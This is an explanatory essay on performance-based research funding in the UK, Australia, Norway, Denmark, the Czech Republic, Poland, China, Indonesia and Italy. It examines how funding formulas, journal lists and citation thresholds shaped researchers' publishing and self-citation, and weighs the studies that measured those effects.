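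When total funding is fixed and more work is rated 4*, the funding per unit of 4* work has to fall. Suppose a subject has £1 million and 100 researchers, and the funder pays for 4* and 3* work at the current ratio of 4 to 1. The table applies the national grades for 2014 and 2021, then adds the 46% increase in staff that came with the all-staff rule.

| | Staff | Funding units | Value of one researcher with only 4* work |
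|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 grades | 100 | 138 | £28,986 |
| 2021 grades, same staff | 100 | 190 | £21,053 |
| 2021 grades, 46% more staff | 146 | 277 | £14,420 |

Higher grades alone cut the price by 27%, and the extra staff bring the total cut to half. The real fall was similar. According to Harris and colleagues, the funding that a top-rated business professor brought in dropped by 45% between the two rounds. A department that keeps the same staff and the same grades while the rest of its subject moves from the first row to the second loses 27% of its grant. Universities therefore have to keep raising their grades just to keep their funding. Jessica Corner, the head of Research England, has promised in *What comes next for Research England* (2026) that mainstream QR will increase over the current spending period. The price will fall again unless mainstream QR grows as fast as the volume of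 highly graded work.

The funding council could also decide which grades would have their funding cut. Kelly gives the weights HEFCE used at first, and Radcliffe lists those used in England from 2010–11.

| Funding year | 4* | 3* | 2* | Value of 4* relative to 3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 2010–11 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2011–12 | 9 | 3 | 0.294 | 3 |
| 2012–13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
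| Since 2015–16 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

2* work lost most of its funding in 2011–12 and the rest a year later, much as 3a and 3b departments had a decade earlier. HEFCE made three of these four changes between exercises, when universities could no longer alter what they had submitted. Universities thus prepare for each round without knowing what the grades will be worth. Before the 2008 round, the Commons committee complained that HEFCE was asking them "to play the game without a rule book". Even so, the committee heard that universities were already advertising more professorships and considering redundancies, presumably because they were confident that higher grades would pay more whatever the exact weights.

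Bekhradnia, who had run several of the early exercises, blames the repeated changes on the system's success. More and more universities improved their grades, while the strongest had little room left to rise, a problem known in AI testing as saturation. Protecting the funding of the strongest then took "ever increasing contortions". These changes only partly worked. According to Radcliffe, the Russell Group's share of QR fell from 71% in 2007–08 to 68% in 2021–22, and then to a projected 64% with the 2021 results. The weights stayed at 4 to 1 after those results.

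Research England is now reviewing the formula. Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025) reports estimates by Jon Collett of the University of Nottingham that funding 4\* and 3\* work at a ratio of 5 to 1 would move only £8 million a year to the Russell Group, while funding 4\* work alone would move £50 million and bring the group's share back to 68%. Robert Van de Noort, vice-chancellor of the University of Reading, warned against funding only 4\* work because many outstanding impact case studies grew out of 3\* research. Doing so would also leave no lower level to cut, and the funding council has relied on cutting lower levels since 2003. If 4\* grades kept spreading, the funder would have to accept a flatter distribution of money or add another grade at the top, as it did in 1996.

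### Size and money

Kelly doubts that the grades make much difference to funding. Kelly compared the 2021–22 mainstream QR grants of 20 English universities in the Russell Group with their REF 2014 results. A university's grant had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of staff it submitted, but only 0.54 with its average grade. Kelly concludes that the government could distribute the money by size and drop the exercise.

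The formula itself produces part of the close match, because it multiplies quality by staff numbers. These universities also differ much more in size than in grades. The largest submitted nearly five times as many staff as the smallest, while their average grades all lay between 3.06 and 3.36. Comparing their grants with a flat rate per head is more informative. The 20 universities shared about £725 million, or roughly £30,100 for each researcher submitted. Paying them all at that rate would have moved about £37 million, or 5% of the total. Imperial College London would have lost the most, around £12 million, which was nearly a quarter of its grant.

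Even that overstates the effect of the grades. Imperial and the London School of Economics had almost the same average grade (3.36 and 3.35), but Imperial received about £39,800 per head and LSE £27,100. Most of that gap must come from the subject cost weights, since the formula pays 1.6 times as much for laboratory science as for most social science.

A more finely divided scale, then, would move very little money among the leading universities, but it would matter more for reputation. Since 2008 newspapers have turned the profiles into averages with two decimal places, a precision that Kelly calls absurd. In a unit with 50 outputs, if the panel moves one paper from 3* to 4*, the average output grade rises by 0.02. Yet universities use rankings based on these averages to decide which departments to expand or close.

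Christopher Smith, the government's choice as the next head of Research England, argued before MPs in November 2026 for a simpler link between results and money, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link* (2026). Paying by size would be about as simple as a formula can get, but Kelly's figures don't show that it would work. Grades vary more outside the Russell Group, so more money would move there. The staff numbers from 2014 were themselves a rough measure of quality, because universities had chosen whom to submit. If universities received the same amount for every researcher regardless of what they wrote, they would put research into as many contracts as they could.

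## Paying for publication counts and journal points

A government can avoid grading research by paying universities for each publication, as Australia did in a simple form in the 1990s. Other countries gave extra points for better journals or for other kinds of work, and each new distinction gave researchers and managers another target.

### Australia's flat rate

In the early 1990s the Australian government began to distribute about 5% of universities' block grants by a research formula, which at first counted only external income. Universities started reporting their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publications and research students to the formula. Linda Butler, a bibliometrician at the Australian National University, calculated how much funding a publication earned a university in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004).

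| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Publications counted | Value of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

The price rose by 2000 because, after an audit, the government cut the kinds of publication it counted from 22 to four: books, book chapters, refereed articles and refereed conference papers. It rose again because the government distributed more of its research money by formula. A book counted as much as five articles. Otherwise the rate was flat, so an article in *Nature* earned a university no more than one in the most obscure refereed journal.

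Universities had to prove that a journal used peer review, unless it appeared in the indexes of the Institute for Scientific Information, such as the Science Citation Index. Indexed journals were therefore the easiest to claim for. To measure how universities responded, Butler sorted the index's journals into quarters by how often their papers were cited, then calculated how Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in each quarter.

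| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Universities published more in the best journals too, but their share of papers in the least cited ones doubled. Butler checked several other explanations. Former colleges that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers grew no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO earned nothing from the formula, and their output trends did not change at the same time. The pattern also appeared in nearly every field, so a few disciplines are unlikely to explain it.

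The comparison is good evidence that something specific to universities changed, but the formula was not the only change. The formula also supplied only a small part of a university's income, and individual academics did not receive the money directly. But *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had "earned" it. A later study by Woelert and McKenzie, cited in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018), found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the national indicators in their internal management. Academics could therefore face strong pressure to publish despite the small national sum.

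### Whether quality fell

Butler's best-known article, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, also published in 2003, makes a stronger claim. It reports that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index rose by 25% in a decade while its citation impact declined relative to other countries. Among 11 OECD countries, Australia fell from sixth place on citation impact in 1988 to tenth in 1993. For years afterwards, researchers and officials cited Australia as a warning against paying per paper.

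In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research both increased after the reforms, and argued that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

The dispute is partly about dates. Australia's fall to tenth place was complete by 1993, the year universities began reporting publications and two years before the formula counted them. The critics thought Butler's data ended too early to test the policy. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019) reports Butler's reply that universities had known the policy was coming and had responded before it took effect. That is plausible for a year or two, especially since the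 1996 payments rewarded papers from 1993 and 1994, but it is less convincing for a decline that began in 1988. However, Butler's article had blamed a wider "culture of evaluation", including policies that individual universities adopted in the late 1980s, and the dates fit this explanation better.

The other part is about what to measure. Suppose a country publishes 50 papers in strong journals, with ten citations each, and 50 in weak journals, with two each, and the two groups then grow at the rates Butler found for the top and bottom quarters of journals.

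| | Papers | Total citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 strong, 50 weak | 600 | 6.0 |
| After | 64 strong, 100 weak | 840 | 5.1 |

Total citations rise by 40% and average citations per paper fall by 15%, although nobody has written a worse paper than before. Someone who cares about the total contribution of Australian research would call this a success, while someone comparing countries by their average paper would see a decline.

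This doesn't fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average also rose. Both could be right if the average fell in the early 1990s and recovered later. They also had citation data for individual articles, whereas Butler's quarters show only which journals the articles appeared in. Butler rejected the assumption that papers in low-impact journals must be poor, and noted that output in high-impact journals had also grown, but more slowly.

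Gareev and Peker report in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) that Martin tried to explain the disagreement in *When social scientists disagree* (2017) and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. In their own study of Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, regions that published more tended to have a smaller share of papers in top-quarter journals but higher citation impact. The choice of quality measure can therefore reverse the conclusion even within one dataset, though their study doesn't test the Australian policy.

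The shift towards less cited journals is better established than a fall in quality. Neither side can show how Australian research would have developed without the formula. Butler's simplest objection is that the government had designed the formula to reward quality, which a publication count does not measure. That objection does not depend on how research would have developed otherwise.

### Removing the count

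The government knew about the problem by June 1999, when a ministerial discussion paper said the count had probably "stimulated an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality" and proposed dropping it. The vice-chancellors' committee objected. According to Butler, publications were supposed to determine 10% of the main research grant, but more than half of the universities received a larger part of their own grant that way, and one received over 40%. The government gave in and kept the count. By 2002 it was paying three times as much for each paper as it had in 2000. Even so, Central Queensland University complained that collecting and checking its publications cost more than they earned.

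Publication counts stayed in the funding formula until a review by Ian Watt, a former senior civil servant. The Australian Department of Education's *Review of Research Policy and Funding Arrangements* (2015) proposed a formula that used only research income and students' completed degrees. According to the department, the government accepted all the recommendations on 6 May 2016. Creative Matters' *Student Completions And Research Income Drivers Of New Research Block Grant Arrangements* (2016) confirms that publication counts were removed from the formula in 2017, with a transition lasting until 2020. The government had first proposed removing them eighteen years before this change.

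Watt expected universities to start responding well before the new rules took full effect, much as Butler thought they had in the 1990s. His review also gave them a different number to raise, since they now gain by winning contracts from business, whether or not the work leads to a publication.

### Australia's journal tiers

Alongside the funding formula, Australia began to grade research by discipline. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a national funding agency, ran the first round of Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA) in 2010. ERA's committees had a list that ranked journals A*, A, B or C.

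The minister, Kim Carr, abolished the tiers on 30 May 2011, before the second round. His statement, published by his department (DIISR) as *Improvements to Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA)* (2011), gives two reasons. Research managers had been setting staff targets for publishing in A and A* journals, and the ARC's analysis showed that the committees hardly needed the tiers because they relied mainly on the list of journals itself. The tiers had therefore changed universities' behaviour more than they had improved the grades.

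From 2012 the committees instead saw a profile of the journals each unit published in most often, and interpreted it using their own knowledge of the field. This removed the official label but did not stop managers from ranking journals. The Australian Business Deans Council still maintains a list with the same four tiers.

Carr also raised the minimum contract for automatic eligibility from 0.1 to 0.4 FTE, twice Britain's 2014 minimum. Universities could still submit people on smaller contracts if they showed an affiliation, for instance through the address on a paper.

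ERA ran again in 2012, 2015 and 2018. The Research on Research Institute's *Australia* reports that its results affected funding in the 2012 and 2015 rounds but not in 2018. In August 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, told the ARC to stop preparing for the 2023 round because of universities' concerns about workload (quoted in Research Professional News' *End of time-consuming Australian research assessment exercise causes both relief and concern*). The ARC then planned a data-driven version for 2024–25 (*ARC welcomes new direction from Government*). A review of the ARC later recommended ending ERA altogether (LabOnline's *ARC review welcomed by industry bodies*), and the government did so in 2023.

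No replacement has started. The Australian Research Council's *Consultation Draft* (2025) proposes dashboards and annual reports, and promises that the agency "will not rank, score or rate institutions". The agency held more than 50 consultation sessions on the idea between July and November 2025, according to *The ARC's Research Insights Capability*. In *Statement of Expectations March 2026*, the minister, Clare (2026), was still asking for options for evaluating the "excellence, impact and depth" of university research, which may be hard to do without ratings.

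### Norway's points

Norway introduced its publication indicator in 2004, and its designers knew about the Australian results. One of their aims was to get Norwegian academics to publish more, especially internationally. To discourage easy publications, they sorted journals and book publishers into two levels, as Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations*. Level 1 was open to any outlet that met basic scholarly standards, such as external peer review. Level 2 was for the leading outlets in each field, which together could account for only about a fifth of the field's publications worldwide.

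| Publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter or paper in a book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Whole book | 5 | 8 |

An institution's points for a publication were

P = w × a/n

where w is the weight in the table, n is the number of authors and a is the number who worked at the institution. Suppose two researchers in Oslo, one in Bergen and one in Sweden publish an article in a level 2 journal. Oslo receives 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 points and Bergen 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The Swedish author's share earns nothing in Norway. Each year the government divided a fixed sum by the total number of points, so the price of a point fell if everyone published more.

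Under these rules, an academic gained from writing quick level 1 papers only by producing more than three in the time needed for one level 2 paper. Adding colleagues' names didn't help either, because the author share split the same points among more people. Authors could still gain points through other choices, such as publication format. Ten authors who wrote a level 1 book together earned 5 points between them, but 7 if each wrote a separate chapter for an edited volume.

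Output rose and the papers' average impact stayed about the same, with no shift towards the lowest-impact journals. Abramo and colleagues take this summary from Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), who compared the Norwegian and Australian systems in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* and saw the Norwegian model as more successful. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the comparison's evidence contradicted this conclusion.

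If average quality rose in Australia under a flat count, which is disputed, then unchanged average quality in Norway doesn't support the use of two levels. The lack of a shift towards weak journals is better evidence for the levels, since the designers had tried to prevent such a shift, but it doesn't show which part of the design worked. Norwegian academics may also have had less to gain from gaming, because the indicator moved only a small part of universities' budgets. However, Technopolis observes that many such systems change behaviour a lot while moving little money, apparently because researchers care more about esteem and careers than about their institution's income. University College Dublin even used a version of the Norwegian model to reward individuals, as Ma (2018) describes in *Responses to Output-Based Research Support Scheme in University College Dublin*.

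### A fix that rewarded extra authors

The author share created a problem of its own. Bloch and Schneider found that it might not reward collaboration properly, according to *Science of science* (2022). A researcher who wrote a paper with one colleague abroad earned half as many points for the university as one who wrote it alone, although working with someone else seldom halves the effort. An official evaluation, which Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider (2015) summarise in *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems*, had also examined how the indicator worked in practice. From 2015 Norway used a new formula:

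P = w × √(a/n) × c

Here c is 1.3 if the paper has an author at a foreign institution and 1 otherwise. In the earlier example, Oslo's points rise from 1.5 to 2.76 and Bergen's from 0.75 to 1.95.

The square root gives more credit to real collaborators, but also to people who only pretend to collaborate. For example, a researcher in Oslo and another in Bergen could each write a level 1 article alone and add the other's name.

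| | Points for each university, old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate articles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same articles with both names on each | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Both universities gain 41% without doing any extra research. The old formula prevented this trick, but the new rule allowed it. The example doesn't show how many researchers took advantage.

Norway removed publications from its funding formula in 2025. The formula now rewards only the credits and degrees that students complete, so no other measure of research has replaced publications. A university that wants more publications has to encourage them through its own budget.

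### Denmark's version

Denmark was the first country to copy the Norwegian model, before there was much evidence about its effects. Unlike Norway, it had no particular change in publishing in mind. Danish research was already international, and for decades it had been among the five most cited in the world relative to its output. According to Schneider, some people involved in the decision thought the model was simply "the one that would cause the least damage".

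The Danish government changed two details of Norway's rules. One change was a minimum author share of one-tenth, so an institution with one of 100 authors on a level 2 article received 0.3 points, ten times as many as under Norway's original rule.

Denmark also kept separate budgets for science and technology, health, social sciences, and the humanities. Its historians and physicists therefore did not compete for the same money, as they had in Norway, where one field could lose funding because another had published more. But a point was worth a different amount in each Danish area. Separate budgets also weakened the reason for measuring every area in the same way, since science could have used citations, for instance, without affecting the humanities.

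The Technical University of Denmark wanted a citation formula. It complained that the indicator rewarded quantity and so put the university at a disadvantage, because its papers were highly cited. Schneider tested the claim on the roughly 8,700 science and technology publications that counted in 2009. The university would have gained from a citation formula, but it was already the biggest beneficiary of the existing one. Schneider also thought citations would be harder for universities to influence and would favour those already ahead.

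Denmark ended the indicator in late 2021 and did not introduce another publication count.

### Points for software in the Czech Republic

The Czech Republic applied one scale of points to a much wider range of results. Researchers called the system the *kafemlejnek*, or coffee grinder, because it took in every kind of work and turned it all into points. Around 2010, an article in a journal with an impact factor earned

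10 + 295 × (1 − N) ÷ (1 + N/0.057)

points, where N is the journal's position in its field, from 0 for the highest impact factor to 1 for the lowest. The formula fell steeply, while most other results had fixed values.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Article in the top journal of its field | 305 |
| Article in a journal a tenth of the way down | 106 |
| Piece of software, prototype or utility model | 40 |
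| Article in the middle journal | 25 |
| Conference paper | 8 |

A utility model, a simpler form of patent usually granted without a full examination, earned more than an article in an average journal and as much as one in a journal about a third of the way down the ranking. A piece of software earned as much as a utility model, and a university had much more control over registering a program than over getting a paper accepted. Five conference papers together earned as much as one program.

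Institutions registered many more of these results, but the national register is weak evidence of how much was new work, because a laboratory that had always written software now had a reason to record it. Publications in indexed journals also rose, as the government had wanted.

The government's research council revised the methodology almost every year. It cut the points for Czech patents that nobody had licensed, and from 2013 it limited what applied results could earn and had experts review some of the best work. The frequent changes left universities unsure how many points their current research would eventually earn. In 2017 the government adopted Methodology 17+, which combines expert panels with bibliometric profiles instead of adding up points for every result. Technopolis names the Czech Republic, along with the UK and Norway, as a main source of evidence on how performance-based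 funding works.

### Poland's ministerial list

Poland relied on a journal list issued by its science minister. Under a 2018 reform, each journal on the list was worth between 20 and 200 points, and the points helped decide each unit's grade, funding and right to award degrees. Polish academics had long called their preoccupation with points *punktoza*, roughly "pointitis".

The reform limited how many papers each researcher could contribute, so a unit could no longer gain by submitting an unlimited number of low-scoring papers. It could gain by replacing a 40-point paper with a 140-point one. The best journal for an author was then one with high points and a good chance of quick acceptance. After the first journal list appeared in 2019, Polish researchers published many more papers with MDPI, a large open-access publisher known for fast decisions. MDPI was also growing in other countries,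 so the list can't account for the whole increase.

An institution could also raise its score by getting the minister to award more points to journals where its researchers already published. In February 2021 the minister, Przemysław Czarnek, added dozens of journals to the list and raised the points of more than 200 others. The country's research evaluation commission had not recommended these changes. Critics complained that they favoured Polish journals in theology and law, and some of the journals had links to institutions that stood to gain. If a journal moves from 40 points to 100, every paper in it counts two and a half times as much, even though the research is the same.

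Czarnek issued further changes later that year and in 2023. After a change of government, the new minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, published a corrected list in January 2024 that followed the commission's recommendations more closely. The minister still had the power to issue the list. In Norway, committees of academics in each field proposed which journals belonged on level 2, and because of the one-fifth cap, promoting one journal usually required demoting another. Poland's list had no comparable limit on how many journals could receive more points.

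### Promotions and cash in Indonesia and China

Individual academics have more reason to respond when publications determine their own promotion or pay. Indonesia's promotion guidelines of 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are usually shorter and quicker to publish. Purnell found that the conference share of Indonesian publications rose far above international norms, with no similar rise elsewhere in South-East Asia. Organisers also held more of the conferences in Indonesia, where local academics could easily attend.

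Purnell measured the share of conference papers because the databases were adding conferences, which would have raised the raw count even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The pattern appeared in both main databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and less strongly in a third, so a recording error is unlikely. The timing alone cannot prove that the guidelines caused the pattern. Indonesia's later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

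From the 1990s, many Chinese universities paid researchers cash for papers in journals indexed by Web of Science, often paying more for journals with a higher impact factor. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments of between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000. Papers also counted towards promotion, so even a hospital doctor with little time for research might need to publish. Companies known as paper mills sold authorship and sometimes entire fabricated papers to people in this position, which goes beyond gaming into fraud.

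In 2011 Chiara Franzoni and colleagues compared submissions to *Science* from countries before and after those countries introduced publication incentives. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but a lower acceptance rate. The likeliest explanation is that researchers started sending in weaker papers for a small chance at a large bonus. Editors and referees then had to read them, so the Chinese bonuses created extra work for people outside China.

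In February 2020 the Chinese education and science ministries issued instructions against judging research by counts of indexed papers. They told universities to stop paying rewards for these papers and not to make the papers a direct condition for hiring or promotion. Evaluators were to read a small number of representative works instead. In basic research, at least a third of these works normally had to come from Chinese journals. The science ministry also required an academic committee to approve the use of research funds for any publication fee above 20,000 yuan.

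The instructions told universities to stop paying per paper, but they also introduced a new quota. Someone who submits five representative works now needs two in Chinese journals, even if their best five all appeared abroad. Chinese output in indexed journals has kept growing since 2020, but research spending has grown too, so the growth doesn't show that universities ignored the instructions. The government has kept the policy and repeated it in later reforms. A university can comply by abolishing its cash bonuses and still favour candidates with long lists of indexed papers, which a ministry would find much harder to detect than a published list of bonuses.

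## Judging researchers by citations

Citations look harder to game than publication counts, because researchers can decide to write another paper but cannot make strangers cite it. Several governments have therefore used citations to judge universities or individual researchers, though Britain rejected a citation formula and lets its panels use the data only as a guide. But researchers can still raise their counts by citing themselves or agreeing with colleagues to cite one another. The best-studied case is Italy, where since 2012 most scientists have needed a good citation record to become professors.

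### The Italian thresholds

Italian academic appointments had long had a reputation for favouritism. Under a law passed in 2010, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor first had to earn a national habilitation, for which regulations of 2011 and 2012 set numerical thresholds. The national evaluation agency, ANVUR, used citations in 109 of 184 academic fields, mainly in science, engineering and medicine. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, list the three indicators for the first round in those fields:

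- the number of journal articles in the previous ten years
- the number of citations to all of the candidate's work, adjusted for the length of their career
- the contemporary h-index

A researcher has an ordinary h-index of 6 if six of their papers have at least six citations each. The contemporary h-index first multiplies each paper's citations by 4 ÷ (age in years + 1), so a citation to this year's paper counts four times as much as one to a three-year-old paper.

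Candidates had to beat the median professor at the rank they wanted on two of the three indicators. Since two of the three used citations, nobody could normally pass on the number of articles alone. A committee of five professors, who had to meet thresholds of their own, then judged everyone who passed. ANVUR counted self-citations like any other citations.

Suppose the median full professor in a field has 20 articles, 145 citations and an h-index of 6 (the ordinary version, to keep the sums simple). A candidate has 15 articles. The top seven have 40, 30, 22, 15, 10, 8 and 6 citations, and the other eight have nine in total. The candidate then writes one more article and cites six of the earlier ones, including the seventh most cited.

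| | Articles | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median professor | 20 | 145 | 6 |
| Candidate before | 15 | 140 | 6 |
| Candidate after | 16 | 146 | 7 |

With six references, a candidate who failed on all three indicators now passes on two. Two candidates who started in this position could also pass without citing themselves if each wrote one article citing six of the other's. This is the simplest kind of citation club, a group whose members trade citations to raise their scores.

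Abramo and colleagues consider self-citation more serious when a minority does it than when everyone does, because a minority can gain at the expense of the rest. If every professor adds six self-citations, the median rises by six and nobody gains.

### Italy and ten other rich countries

A careful citation club is almost invisible in individual records, since its members don't cite themselves unusually often. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for its effects in the citations of a whole country instead. They defined a country's "inwardness" as

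I = S ÷ C × 100

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers from a given year and S is the number of those that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. An Italian who cites an Italian adds to S whether or not they are the same person, so the measure covers both self-citation and clubs. A high value is not suspicious in itself. Large countries have more of their own work to cite, and international collaboration raises inwardness too. What would suggest gaming is a sudden rise in one country that its neighbours don't share.

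Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% to 30.7% for papers published between 2000 and 2016, moving it from sixth to second among the G10's eleven countries, behind the United States. Until 2009, Italy's inwardness had moved in parallel with that of Britain, Germany and France.

| | Rise in 2000–2008 (points) | Rise in 2008–2016 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
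| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| G10 average | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Inwardness in the other ten countries rose by an average of 3.6 points in the second period. If Italy's had risen by the same amount, it would have reached about 26%. To reach 30.7%, Italians would have had to add about seven domestic citations for every 100 that their papers would otherwise have received. This is a rough upper estimate of the gaming, because the rules may not have caused the whole difference.

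International collaboration can't explain the difference, because Italy's stayed comparatively low and did not rise unusually. Baccini and colleagues also considered whether Italian researchers had begun to specialise in narrower topics, with fewer other people to cite. They had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible that researchers in so many fields would have done it at once and only in Italy.

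The rise began around 2010, slightly before the rules took effect. The rules could still explain this early start, because the measure assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper. A researcher who in 2013 began citing their own work from 2010 would have raised the figure for 2010. Later rounds of the habilitation also counted citations only to papers from the previous 10 or 15 years, so, as Baccini and colleagues point out, citations to recent work count for longer.

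The pattern across subjects fits their explanation less well, because the promotion thresholds alone do not predict where the increases occurred. Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 subject categories, including economics, social sciences and the arts and humanities, although ANVUR did not use citations for habilitation in economics or the humanities. ANVUR did use them in physics, where Italy did not have the largest rise. The national research assessment also graded articles partly by citations, which may account for some of the rise in the exempt subjects, and the database covers Italian work in the humanities poorly.

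### A rebuttal from the top of the rankings

The Italian press covered the findings widely, and D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) replied the next month in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*. They used a new database of the world's roughly 100,000 most cited scientists. For the 2,303 Italians on the 2017 list and their counterparts in five other countries, they divided each person's self-citations by their citations from others. The Italian distribution looked much like those of France, Germany and Japan, and it had not shifted upwards from that of a second list based on whole careers. The 2017 list also had 11.5% more Italians than the career list, while each of the other five countries had fewer. D'Antuono and Ciavarella gave ANVUR's evaluations some of the credit.

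But this group had little reason to game the thresholds, because the 100,000 most cited of the 7.5 million scientists in the database would usually beat the median professor easily. The people with the most to gain from six extra citations were just below the median, and few of them would be on the list. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves thought the effect was probably concentrated among less cited scientists.

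Some of the paper's figures, however, suggest that self-citation mattered more in Italy than in the other countries. Forty-eight of the Italians, or 2.1%, had at least as many citations from themselves as from everyone else, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% elsewhere. When self-citations were removed, the Italians who lost places in their national ranking fell by an average of 19.5%, against 10% to 12% in Britain, the United States, France and Japan. The paper makes a good case that Italy's leading scientists did not owe their position to self-citation, but it hardly tests what happened among candidates for promotion.

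### Fifteen thousand professors

Abramo and colleagues matched publication records to 15,037 Italian professors in fields with citation thresholds and compared their self-citation rates in 2008–2012 and 2013–2017. They counted a self-citation only when the professor, not a co-author, cited the professor's own paper. The average rose from 1.74 to 2.00 self-citations per publication.

Professors also had more earlier papers to cite by the second period, so the raw increase overstates the change in behaviour. To correct for this, the study used the model

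log θ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + v

where θ is a professor's expected number of self-citations per publication in a given year and v stands for lasting differences between individuals. The x terms include the number of papers available to cite, the number of co-authors, the range of subjects, the field and the academic rank. They also include the general trend over time and a switch that turns on in 2013, when papers written in response to the new rules could first have appeared.

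After these corrections, self-citation rose by 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers at the earlier average. The increase also depended on how much a professor still had to gain.

| Position after the first round | Increase in self-citation |
|---|---|
| Assistant or associate professors without habilitation | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors qualified for the next rank | 4.2% |
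| Associate professors qualified for the top rank | 3.3% |

This ordering is the best evidence that the incentive mattered, since the people who still had to pass changed the most and those who had just qualified for the top rank changed the least. The incentive for full professors is less clear. They had no further promotion to seek, but they needed to meet thresholds to sit on the committees, and they may have cited themselves more in papers they wrote with junior colleagues.

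Part of the gap between groups could also be regression to the mean. Before 2013, those who later qualified had cited themselves more than full professors with similar records, and those who did not qualify had cited themselves less. Groups that start unusually high or low tend to move back towards the average, which would produce some of the same pattern without any gaming.

Most professors increased their self-citation, but about 41% did not, and only 22 people showed an extreme rise.

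### What citation data can show about intent

Baccini and colleagues infer intent by elimination. They divide a country's self-citations into those that arise normally from research and those that people add to raise their scores. They find no good reason for the normal kind to have jumped in Italy, so they conclude that the jump came from citations added to raise scores.

This argument works only if it covers every innocent explanation, and Abramo and colleagues suggest another. Authors who know that citations will affect their careers may take more care to cite relevant work of their own that they used to leave out. That response to the rules would raise their scores without improving their research, though no single reference would be improper. An author may also cite a paper both because it is relevant and because the citation will raise their score.

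Abramo and colleagues also object that the country measure counts citations towards Italy's inwardness that no Italian made. This happens, for example, when an American cites a paper by an Italian and another American. They object too that the measure includes researchers in companies, who didn't need a habilitation. These flaws make the level of inwardness hard to interpret, but they applied to every country and before 2010 as well, so they don't easily explain why Italy's trend changed.

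Country data can therefore show that citation habits changed, roughly when, and by how much compared with elsewhere, but not who changed or why. Data on individuals show who changed, but miss citation clubs, whose members cite each other. Getting closer to intent would require showing specialists an undated sample of self-citations from before and after 2012 and asking which ones the papers needed.

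### Fifty countries

*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) extended the comparison to the 50 countries with at least 100,000 publications in Scopus. It also corrected a flaw in the earlier study, which had counted all citations up to a fixed end date. Recent papers had less time to collect citations, and self-citations usually come first, so inwardness appeared to rise everywhere. The new study counted only citations from the year of publication and the year after, and found that inwardness fell in most countries. Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10 from 2010 onwards.

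Besides the broad measure, they used a narrow one that counts a citation only if an author of the cited paper also wrote the citing one. They then compared the shapes of the countries' curves, using the distance

d = √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between two countries' rates over the 24 years. The distance is 0 if the two curves move together perfectly and 2 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Most countries formed one cluster. Twelve stood apart on both measures: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. In Indonesia, Russia and Ukraine, a falling rate had turned into a rising one.

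China shows why two measures are useful. Its broad rate rose by 24 points between 1996 and 2018, while its narrow rate fell by 22 points. Chinese researchers increasingly cited one another but relied less on their own papers, as one would expect in a country whose research was growing quickly.

Baccini and Petrovich looked into the policies of the twelve countries and found that all had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations.

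| Country | Example of a reward |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Payments from 2002 based on publications, citations and journal impact factors |
| Malaysia | A 2007 plan that judged publication quality by the share of staff with at least 100 citations |
| Indonesia | A national index from 2017 that combined papers, citations and the h-index, used for grants and promotions |
| Egypt | University awards to individuals for citations |

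In Indonesia, several of the top scorers turned out to have cited themselves excessively, published many papers in poor journals or joined networks that traded citations.

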